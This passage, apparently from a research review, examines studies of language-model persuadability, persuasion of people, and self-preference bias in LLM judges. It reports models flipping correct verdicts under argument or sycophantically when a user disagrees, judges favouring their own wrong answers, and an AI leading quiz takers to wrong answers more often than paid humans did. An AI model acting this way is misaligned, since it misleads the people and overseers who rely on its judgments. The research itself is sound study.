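This doesn't show that stories are the best way to persuade a model, because participants chose what to say, and those who told stories may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the chatbot. The chatbot may also have accommodated a user who had shared something personal out of sycophancy, without giving the story much weight as evidence. To separate the effect of human authorship from these effects, the experiment would need a group of chatbots whose "user" was another model telling its own stories.

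### Which reader, and which AI author?

Because some models yield to almost anything, researchers running the missing experiment would also need to choose carefully which models to test. Nikeghbal and colleagues had seven models answer multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it a model-written argument for a wrong option, without suggesting that a user disagreed. Qwen3.5 35B abandoned its correct answer 17.5% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 97.3% of the time. The rate also varied by subject, averaging 21% across models for elementary mathematics and 81% for moral disputes. These averages include some trials in which the researchers told the model that the argument was its own.

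A reader that switches 97% of the time is of little use for comparing authors, because one author can hardly do better than another. Jeong and colleagues ran into a similar problem with the same Llama model. In the baseline condition, which used no persuasion tactic, the model changed its stance and kept the new one in 87% of trials. With each of five tactics, such as appeals to authority or to evidence, the figure was lower, at 66–81%. Someone who tested only this model could easily conclude that persuasion tactics backfire. But with GPT-4.1 nano as the reader, all five tactics beat the baseline.

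The persuasiveness of AI-written arguments also depends on which model wrote them. When Nikeghbal and colleagues tested arguments by different models on each reader model, the choice of reader explained about 77% of the variation in how often answers changed, and the choice of writer explained 12%. Still, the writers differed widely. Of the arguments that changed the most models' answers on each question, GPT-5.1 wrote 24.4% and Llama 3.1 8B wrote 3.7%, though Llama had also refused to write about 41% of the arguments requested from it. Human-written arguments might well do better than Llama's and worse than GPT-5.1's.

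### How results depend on the measure

How AI models rank as persuaders depends on the test. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models. The tasks included getting a simulated person to eat less meat, convincing another model of a false claim and talking it into donating money. The tests did not rank the models in roughly the same order, as they should have if all nine measured the same ability.

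The tests ranked the models differently. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The Spearman correlation between rankings, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.25 among the eight tests that gave reliable results. Most of this agreement came from small, weak models ranking near the bottom. Among the five frontier models, the average was 0.00.

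Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Some models declined to manipulate or deceive, and the main analysis scored a refusal as a failure to persuade. In the false-claim test, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead of defending it in 64% of its paragraphs. When the researchers counted only the paragraphs in which a model argued as instructed, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63%. Likewise, if human and AI authors were both asked to defend falsehoods and only the humans complied, AI-written arguments would look weaker than they are.

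The type of task may matter as well. Author rankings from the five reliable tests of honest persuasion correlated moderately with one another (0.56 on average), while those from the three reliable tests of manipulation were almost uncorrelated (0.03). With so few tests, this pattern could be due to chance. Changing the reader made less difference to the rankings. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two of the tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the reader instead of GPT-4.1 mini, and the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. How readily a model changes its answer varies enormously, but these two readers produced similar rankings of which authors were more persuasive.

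Only one of the nine tests compares AI-written text with human-written text. In that test, a model rewrites a person's text to make it more persuasive, and a program trained on human judgments scores the two versions against each other. The score estimates which version people would find more persuasive but doesn't measure whether either one changes a reader's answer.

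## Are AI-written arguments simply better?

A model may favour AI text simply because the text is better. "Better" could mean more convincing or more often right, and an argument can be one without the other. Researchers can test the first on people and the second on questions with known answers.

### Do AI arguments persuade people more?

Older evidence suggested that AI-written arguments aren't better. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI agents were about as persuasive as humans overall. But the AI agents included virtual assistants and robot journalists, and the review came out in 2023, so it is weak evidence about today's language models.

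*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines seven experiments, all of which compared language models directly with people. Together they had 17,422 participants and made 12 separate comparisons. The effect is measured with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread of individual responses. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect. The pooled result was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so there was no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people.

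However, the studies' results differed, and about 76% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The model, the topic and the format (a single message or a conversation) together accounted for most of this variation, but the researchers warn that an analysis with so many factors and only 12 results can easily fit noise.

Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, the format closest to what a reader model usually gets. All seven involved GPT-4 or an older model, and two measured only how effective people thought a message was.

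*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis in which AI agents searched for studies and pooled the results, gave a higher figure, a *g* of 0.143 in favour of AI. One of its eight studies should not have been included because it measured which messages people preferred. The question given to the agents also allowed comparisons with any message not written by a language model, even if no person had written it. The earlier, lower figure is therefore the better estimate for the period it covers, which ends in May 2025.

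One of the seven studies in the first analysis, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), paid its human persuaders for success. Participants took a quiz of ten two-option questions and were paid for correct answers. A chat partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them toward the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The table shows how often participants chose the answer their partner argued for.

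| Partner argued for | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid human |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Overall | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when arguing for wrong answers than for right ones, though there was less room for a lead on right answers because most people chose them anyway. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. This fell to 62.4% when a human partner argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did.

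Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by roughly a point with each question. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant lead overall, but it too was better than people at promoting wrong answers.

### Experts lose to AI, until it has to write like them

Newer models have a clearer advantage, at least in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. They didn't know whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

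The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In the fourth experiment, each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 15p more on average than those who had chatted with canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity.

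Much of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

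The researchers had also told the AI to focus on providing information. An earlier study of 19 models and 707 political issues found that this strategy was the most effective (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*).

Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation was also almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up.

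Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4.

### What this does to the human baseline

The human participants in these conversations moved 4.6 points further for the AI than for the debaters. A model that read the conversations and showed the same difference would be matching them, so it would show no extra response to AI authorship.

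But a baseline from one kind of text can't be used for another. Experimenters often give reader models single texts and usually try to keep the lengths similar. In Anthropic's 2024 study, where the human and AI arguments were equally long, both persuaded people about equally. This fits the idea that AI is more persuasive in conversations largely because it says more. In the product test by Laurito and colleagues, people preferred the human descriptions. AI's success in long chats therefore can't explain why a model prefers a short AI-written product description.

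Matching people's reactions is also a low standard when people are wrong. Claude led more quiz takers to wrong answers than the paid humans did. A model that reacted as the quiz takers did would show no bias relative to the human baseline, but it would still make more mistakes after reading Claude's arguments than after reading the paid humans' arguments.

### Earned and harmful preference

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used three sets of questions with known answers: maths problems, multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge, and programming tasks. Eleven judge models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. To tell when a judge had good reason to prefer its own answer, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

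A judge's preference for itself is *earned* (they call it legitimate) when it picks its own answer and that answer is right. It is *harmful* when the judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one. The researchers measured each with a different rate:

- **Earned share:** of all the times the judge picked its own answer, how often that answer was right.
- **Harmful rate:** of all the times the judge was wrong and the other model was right, how often the judge picked its own answer anyway.

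Strong judges had high earned shares and high harmful rates. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5 72B's were 96.6% and 86%. This can happen because a strong judge is rarely wrong, so its harmful choices barely affect the earned share. In an invented example of 1,000 pairs, the judge is right 960 times and wrong 40 times. It picks its own answer in 950 of the pairs where it is right and 34 of those where it is wrong. Its earned share is 950 / (950 + 34) = 96.5%, and its harmful rate is 34 / 40 = 85%.

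When a strong judge prefers its own answer, that answer is therefore usually the better one. On the other two sets of questions, this was true of between 81% and 89% of the cases in which the largest Qwen and Llama models preferred their own answers.

But a high earned share doesn't show that the judge can tell which answer is better. In the invented example, a judge that always voted for its own answer without reading anything would have an earned share of 96%. The study also found that models which solve more problems are more accurate judges (correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.90), but this finding has the same problem, because a judge that always voted for its own answer would also become more accurate as its answers improved.

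The harmful rate is more revealing because it covers the cases where a judge is wrong to vote for itself. But it may not measure favouritism, since a judge that has failed a problem may also be unable to recognise the right answer. A student who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will mark a classmate's 56 as wrong, no matter who wrote the 54.

### Another model's wrong answer as a control

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by giving the judge someone else's 54. Their method has four steps:

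1. Take a question that the judge got wrong and a rival model got right.
2. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model, keep the rival's right answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for the wrong one.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average over all such questions.

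If the judge is just bad at the question, it should vote for both wrong answers about equally often, so only a difference above zero counts as self-preference.

The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and nine datasets. The table shows some of the results. The fourth column is the second minus the third. For summaries, "wrong" means the worse of two summaries according to GPT-5.

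| Judge and task | Votes for own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, maths | 42.7% | 41.3% | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Gemma votes for other models' wrong maths answers almost as often as for its own (42.7%), so without the control it would appear to favour itself more than it does. GPT-4 was *less* likely to vote for its own poor summary than for another model's, though this rests on only 59 examples. This result is more surprising because it comes from a repeat of the summary experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, a well-known source for the claim that models favour their own writing.

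Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the individual results remained statistically significant, but most of those were much smaller. The larger Qwen models still favoured themselves fairly consistently, as did seven of the eleven judges on factual knowledge.

The correction also changes which judges look worst. On the programming tasks, Qwen2.5 72B looked relatively fair before the correction, with one of the lowest rates (25.8%), but it had the highest corrected rate (10.3 points).

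Some wrong answers may be more tempting than others, and the judge found its own plausible enough to give. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only third models that had given the *same* wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise, so a shared mistake doesn't seem to explain the remaining effect.

The control also casts doubt on a finding by Chen, Wei and colleagues that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. With the control, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped some judges, but the Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more when they reasoned.

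### Answers of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only answers that are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both explained how to clean a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

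Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good answers by others. A win counted only if the model picked its own answer in both orders. For a baseline, the researchers had the model compare pairs of answers by other models, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and recorded how often the target won in both orders. The bias score is the difference between the two rates.

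LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score:

0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest:

0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. If models generally had a strong preference for their own writing, far more than eight should have favoured their own answers.

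The count of nine is less reliable than it appears, because four of those models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, Mistral Nemo and Llama 3.1 8B) rarely gave the same verdict when the order of the answers was switched. The baseline shows this. It uses every pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer serving once as the target. Only one of the two can win consistently, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. For these four models it was 0.11 or lower, so their verdicts changed with the order on more than three quarters of the pairs. Their negative scores therefore rest on few consistent verdicts, whereas Claude was consistent on about 84% of pairs.

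This also limits what the positive scores mean. The baseline corrects for inconsistency, but it can't remove the effect of a judge's preference for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. If LongCat favors answers with many headings and also writes that way, it will score above the baseline even if it favors that style equally in other models' answers.

Other recent experiments also give mixed results. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the uncorrected scores that judges gave their own work ranged from 1.09 points higher than those they gave others' work, for Kimi K2.6, to 0.90 points lower, for a small Qwen model. The study reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared once it controlled for other differences. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) found little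 or no self-preference in four models that revised text to meet checkable instructions. By contrast, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found at least some self-preference in every model it tested as a judge of image captions, though GPT-4o had relatively little.

### Topics with no right answer

Most persuasion concerns questions with no settled correct answer, such as whether to raise a tax. Part of the "simply better" explanation can still be tested on these questions because, as Chen, Wei and colleagues point out, someone can check a persuasive essay's factual claims and reasoning. If the AI-written essay has fewer errors, that is a good reason for a model to favor it. But checking could also favor the human-written essay. In the conversations with debaters and canvassers, some AI models' claims were more accurate than the human persuaders' claims, and other models'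 claims were far less accurate.

Researchers often use other models to decide which argument is better. For open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues took the majority verdict of three models from different companies, but warn that these verdicts may have their own biases. Some self-preference remained after the control on these tasks. With general requests, for instance, Gemma 2 9B voted for its own worse answer 22.9 points more often than for another model's.

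Researchers can test for self-preference without deciding which answer is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the average rank the same answer gets from other models. Because the answer stays the same, its quality cancels out. The same method would work for arguments about taxes.

However, a preference that all the models share cancels out as well. Suppose that human readers would give an AI-written essay 7 out of 10, and that every model adds a point because it likes AI prose. The model that wrote the essay gives it 8, the other models also give it 8, and the measured bias is zero. Yang and colleagues' equal-quality pairs have a similar weakness, because two AI models decided which answers were equal. (Three human experts sorted some of the hardest cases, and their groupings agreed with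 the models' scores on 79.8% of pairs. But all the answers came from AI, so this couldn't reveal a general preference for AI over human writing.)

On opinion topics, the only way to tell whether models overrate AI arguments is to measure how much the same arguments persuade people. Those measurements also have to be recent, because the arguments in Anthropic's study date from 2024 and today's models may write more convincing ones.

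## Does a model's own writing sway it more than another model's?

A model may often pick its own text because that text appeals to every model, or because it tends to pick AI-written text, whichever model wrote it. The *own-model premium* is the preference for its own text that remains after subtracting both effects. To measure it, researchers need several models that each write texts and read one another's.

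The figures in this table are invented. They show how often each of two models picks an AI-written description over a human-written one.

| Text by | Model A picks it | Model B picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% |
| Model B | 60% | 50% |

Model A picks its own text 80% of the time and model B's 60%, while B picks A's text 70% of the time and its own 50%. Both models therefore pick A's text 20 points more often than B's, and A picks AI text 10 points more often than B does, whichever model wrote it. These two differences account for all four figures, so neither model shows an added preference for its own writing.

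### Splitting a preference into its parts

Żatuchin used this approach to reanalyse the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models described products, papers and films, and the same five chose between those descriptions and human-written ones. Each kind of item gives a grid of 25 cells, one for every pairing of writer and reader. The model for each cell is:

*y*<sub>ij</sub> = μ + *a*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>j</sub> + γ[i = j] + *e*<sub>ij</sub>

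- *y*<sub>ij</sub> is how often reader *j* picked writer *i*'s text over the human one, as a share of valid choices.
- μ is the overall level.
- *a*<sub>i</sub> is the generator effect: how much more or less often readers in general pick writer *i*'s text.
- *b*<sub>j</sub> is the selector effect: how much more or less often reader *j* picks AI text in general.
- γ is the own-model premium. The bracket equals 1 when the reader and the writer are the same model, and 0 otherwise.
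- *e*<sub>ij</sub> is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

In a complete grid, γ is the average of the five own-text cells minus the average of the other twenty. Each writer and each reader appears once among the five and four times among the twenty, so their general effects cancel. In the invented example, γ is (80 + 50)/2 − (70 + 60)/2 = 0. If each model picked its own text 6 points more often, the first average would rise from 65 to 71 and γ would be 6 points.

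Żatuchin used a permutation test to check whether γ could be due to chance. If there is no premium, it shouldn't matter which reader counts as "self" for each writer. The test matches writers with readers in other ways, for example by treating Llama as the "self" for GPT-4's text, and recalculates γ each time. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match them, including the true one. The *p*-value is the share of the 120 matchings that give a γ at least as large as the true matching does, so it can't be lower than 1/120, or about 0.008.

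| Items | Own text picked | Other models' text picked | γ | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +0.013 | 0.24 |
| Abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −0.010 | 0.74 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +0.054 | 0.07 |
| All three | | | +0.019 | 0.14 |

None of these premiums is statistically significant. If models were swayed more by their own writing, the model most swayed by each writer's text should usually be the writer itself. This happened in 4 of 15 cases, and chance would produce about 3.

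### How large a premium could the test have missed?

The combined test gave a null result, though in Żatuchin's simulations it would have detected a true premium of 5 percentage points 97% of the time. Separate tests would have detected it 82% of the time for products, 88% for abstracts and only 42% for films. The data can't rule out a premium of 3 points, but one much above 4 is unlikely. By comparison, the five models picked GPT-4's product descriptions between 41 and 59 points more often than people did. So almost all of the preference for AI-written product descriptions is a *shared preference*, common to models from different companies.

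Żatuchin declares a commercial interest in the answer. If models prefer the same writing, a single text can appeal to all of them, but if each model strongly prefers its own, a writer would need a different text for each.

Żatuchin also ran a more conventional regression that treated the 21,828 individual choices as the evidence. It gave a different answer, showing a highly significant premium overall, driven by the films. But the cells varied about four times as much as chance in individual choices would predict, so thousands of choices by the same few models provide less evidence about models in general than such a large number normally would.

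The position bias described earlier can also make a model appear to favor or disfavor its own writing. Other models picked Llama's product descriptions about 20 points more often than Llama did, because position bias decided Llama's choice on 72% of those items, against 26% for the other models. On the items where the text decided the choice, Llama picked its own descriptions 2 points more often than the other models did.

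Adding models would help more than adding trials to detect a smaller premium. In a five-model experiment, going from 200 to 3,000 trials per cell would raise the chance of detecting a 5-point premium from 66% to 85%. Going from five models to eight would raise it as much with only 200 trials per cell.

### When a model's own text repeats its own beliefs

Żatuchin ran the same test on data from Tan and colleagues, who had four models answer questions using a Wikipedia passage and a generated passage that supported different answers. The premium was larger, with a γ of +0.148. Four models can be matched in only 24 ways, and the true matching gave the largest γ, so *p* is 1/24, or 0.042. The scores run from −1 to 1, twice the range of a share from 0 to 1, so the premium is equivalent to about 7 percentage points.

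This may have little to do with who wrote the passage. A passage that a model writes from memory tends to repeat what the model already believes, so the grid can't show whether the model favors its own text or agrees with the content. In the product test, by contrast, both descriptions came from the same facts.

The film summaries may have the same problem. The models also wrote those from memory, so a model reading its own summary would find a plot that matches its own recall of the film. That could be why films had the largest premium of the three, although the film data are also the noisiest.

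Other evidence suggests that it matters a lot whether a model already agrees with an argument. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues found that LLM judges scored a bare assertion that matched their training higher than a well-made argument against it, even when told to judge only the rhetoric.

Tan and colleagues' data also suggest that most of a model's apparent preference for its own text extends to text by another model in its family. The four readers were two GPT models and two Llama models. The average score was 0.595 for a model's own passages, 0.555 for passages by the other model in its family and 0.393 for passages by models in the other family.

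### Can a model talk itself out of a verdict?

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tests whether models give way to an argument, which is different from choosing a product or adopting a fact from a passage. It covers nine AI judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a chatbot's reply is safe, whether a comment is toxic or whether an AI wrote a text. The researchers mostly chose borderline cases, where they expected verdicts to be unstable.

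Each judge first gave a verdict with no pressure. The researchers then challenged it with scripted messages of four kinds:

- a request to reconsider
- a counterargument
- a counterargument credited to an expert
- a claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed

They also tried a mixture of these. In the harshest test, a persuader model read the whole conversation and wrote a new argument against the verdict each turn, for up to ten turns. The persuaders were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, and each also argued with itself.

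The claim about three reviewers flipped 19% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the task, and the AI persuaders flipped 62% to 91%. The second range appears to count a verdict as flipped if any of the three persuaders succeeded, and a single persuader flipped about half of all verdicts. Repeating the question or making trivial changes to the prompt changed only 2–9% of verdicts. Verdicts on whether an AI had written a text were the least stable.

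On the tasks with known answers, 70% of the flips caused by AI persuaders moved the verdict away from the truth. That figure could arise even if false arguments work no better than true ones, because the persuaders always argued against the judge's current verdict, and a judge that is usually right has more correct verdicts to flip. If a judge starts out right 70% of the time, flipping its verdicts at random would also make 70% of the flips harmful. Overall, though, the arguing still made the judges less accurate.

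Claude Opus looked especially vulnerable to its own arguments. It flipped 70% of its own verdicts, 62% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47% of those by other companies' models. In all six combinations of task and rating scale for which the study gives separate figures, Opus flipped its own verdicts more often than other judges', by 15 to 57 percentage points. The researchers suggest that Opus may exploit implicit knowledge of how it reasons.

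The pattern doesn't hold in every case. On average, GPT-5.4 was only slightly better at persuading itself than at persuading other models, and on one safety task it was 19 points worse. Grok's arguments reversed 19% of its own verdicts, about half the rate for other models' verdicts.

### Is Opus its own best persuader, or just easy to persuade?

These comparisons keep the persuader the same and change the judge, so they mix any extra effect of a model's own writing with differences in how easily each judge is persuaded. This matters because Nikeghbal et al. and Zhao et al. both found that the results depend much more on which model is being persuaded than on which is persuading.

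The two-way model could separate the two effects, but it needs the flip rate for every pair of persuader and judge, including how often GPT-5.4 and Grok flipped Opus's verdicts. *Jagged Judges* reports only averages for a persuader against itself, its relatives and all other models, which aren't enough to estimate γ.

The study also reports how often each judge kept its verdict across all the kinds of pressure, which allows a rougher check. Opus changed its verdict 48.8% of the time, about 15 points more than the 34.2% average for the other eight judges. The table compares this general difference with each persuader's apparent advantage when the judge is the same model.

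| Persuader | Flips its own verdicts | Flips other judges' verdicts | Difference in points | General difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 48.9% | 21.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 64.5% | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Grok 4.1 (reasoning) | 19% | 38.4% | −19.4 | −19.1 |

The last two columns are close for all three models. Grok seems bad at persuading itself mainly because it is hard to persuade in general, as the steadiest of the nine judges. Differences in how easily judges are persuaded also account for about two thirds of Opus's apparent self-persuasion, leaving around 6 points.

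The most extreme result also shrinks once we account for how often Opus changes its verdicts in general. In a task about whether replies to political questions hedged, Opus flipped 99.5% of its own verdicts and 42.6% of other judges', a difference of 57 points. But across all kinds of pressure on that task, Opus changed its verdict 81.5% of the time and the other judges changed theirs 36.2% of the time, which is already a difference of 45 points.

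The remaining 6 points are too uncertain to count as evidence of a premium. The general rates combine scripted and adaptive pressure, and a judge may resist one better than the other. They also include some of the self-persuasion they are supposed to correct for. The check can't rule out a real premium for Opus, but it shows that the reported differences of 15 to 57 points greatly overstate it.

### Showing a model its own earlier decision

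A model also reads its own writing in any long conversation, because its earlier answers stay in its context. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested whether this makes a model stick to those answers. They used 15 court cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had no agreed right answer, because appeal judges had disagreed on them.

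Each model first decided a case from the facts and the central legal question. Suttle and Lillis then gave it an argument for the other side in two ways. In one, the input contained the facts and the argument, with no sign that the model had already decided the case. In the other, the input contained the model's earlier decision, followed by a user message containing the argument. The researchers expected the earlier decision to anchor the model and make it harder to persuade.

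The table shows how often some of the models changed their decision.

| Reader | Argument alone | Own decision, then argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (longer reasoning) | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (no reasoning) | 29% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (longer reasoning) | 7% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (reasoning) | 74% | 46% |
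| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | 93% | 69% |

The earlier decision anchored the GPT models and the large open models, but for GPT-5.1 the effect is small and may be partly noise. Even with no argument, GPT-5.1 gave its usual decision only 93% of the time, so it would sometimes have changed its decision anyway when deciding from scratch.

All four Claude models did the opposite, changing their decision far more often when they could see it, by 31 to 59 points. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, which is plausible because only the second version of the test contains a user who disagrees with the model. Kim and Khashabi also found that most models gave way more often to a user's objection than to the same reasoning in a side-by-side comparison.

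The experiment adds both the model's own words and a dispute with a user, so it can't isolate the effect of the words. Isolating it would require a version in which the decision in the conversation came from another model. The result does show that a model doesn't reliably stand by its own reasoning, even when that reasoning is in view.

GPT-5.1 wrote all the arguments in this test, including the ones it read itself. When given the argument alone, it changed its decision 17–19% of the time, far less often than most of the other models, so its own writing clearly didn't have an overwhelming effect on it. But the test included no arguments by other models for comparison, so a modest advantage for its own writing could have gone unnoticed.

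In the study's main test, two models argued opposite sides of a case and a third judged it. The judges, which included GPT, Claude and Gemini models, consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive. Two law graduates also compared the arguments, and neither ranked GPT-4o last. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their rankings are a weak baseline. Still, the agreement among the model judges fits Żatuchin's finding that models from different companies have similar preferences.

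### Text by a model's relatives

Models from one company often share training data and methods, so a model acting as a judge may favour text from related models even if it has no special preference for its own. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The judges compared pairs of answers to 194 open-ended requests, saw each pair in both orders, and never judged their own answers.

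The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders. An answer scores 1 if it wins both times and 0 if it loses both times, and each answer scores 0.5 if the verdict changes with the order. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average score of 0.620 and the other three families' answers 0.460, a difference of 0.16. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501. By this measure, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased toward Qwen's answers, while the Yi judge looks fair.

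But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the group and Yi's were the weakest. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the answers fixed and changed the judge:

Qwen's answers: 0.620 from the Qwen judge − 0.544 from the other judges = 0.076

Yi's answers: 0.497 from the Yi judge − 0.421 from the other judges = 0.076

The two judges favoured their own families by the same amount. The first method had exaggerated Qwen's bias and hidden Yi's. With the corrected method, all four families showed a significant lift, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, averaging 6.7.

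Differences in quality don't seem to explain the lift. On the pairs where two human annotators agreed about which answer was better, controlling for their choice did not reduce it. The real preference may be stronger than 6.7 points, because 55% of the judges' verdicts flipped with the order of the answers and were counted as ties. On the pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift was 21 points. However, judges that flipped less often contributed more of those pairs, so this figure isn't a corrected estimate for all four families.

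Familiar wording may account for much of the effect. Judges gave each token (a word or piece of a word) about twice the probability in text from models in their own family as in text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this predictability measure to their statistical model, the coefficient for family fell by 61% but remained significant. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because models in the same family may also have learned similar standards for a good answer.

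Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Żatuchin cites Philipp and colleagues' study of clinical answers, which found lifts of 6.6 points within the GPT family and 11.5 within the Gemma family. But in the product, abstract and film data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 picked each other's text about 2 points less often than the two-way model predicts. One pair of models is too little evidence to rule out a family effect.

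*Jagged Judges* also contains weak evidence that models are swayed more by arguments from a closely related model. The reasoning version of Grok flipped 55% of the non-reasoning version's verdicts, compared with 36% of the verdicts by other companies' models. The non-reasoning version was slightly harder to persuade overall than those other models, so general persuadability can't explain the gap. Opus and GPT-5.4 also persuaded models from their own companies more often than models from other companies, but the models from their own companies were easier to persuade in general, which may explain the difference.

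Judges gave text from related models an extra 6.7 points, more than Żatuchin's upper limit of about 4 for a model's *own* text. The difference between the tasks may explain this. In the product test, the models all worked from the same list of features, so their descriptions differed mainly in wording. Answers to open-ended requests can also differ in what they cover, what they recommend and how much detail they give, so a judge and related models have more to agree on.

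## Do models recognise their own writing, and does that cause the preference?

One proposed cause of a model's preference for its own text is *self-recognition*, the ability to tell its own output from text by others. A model judging texts would favour those it recognises as its own. But it could instead favour the style they are written in, without recognising that it wrote them.

Self-recognition in this strict sense can't explain a general preference for AI text. The five models tested by Laurito and colleagues chose GPT-4's product descriptions far more often than people did, but four of the five were reading another model's work. Recognition could explain those four models' choices only if they mistook GPT-4's text for their own, or recognised it as AI-written and favoured it for that reason. They would also have had to do this unprompted, since nobody had told them that authorship was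 at issue.

### The summary experiments

The causal claim comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries.

The pairwise test gave a model its own summary and one by a person or another model. The model had to choose which summary it had written and, in a separate query, which it preferred. The individual test gave the model a single summary, and the model had to either judge whether it had written the summary or rate it from 1 to 5.

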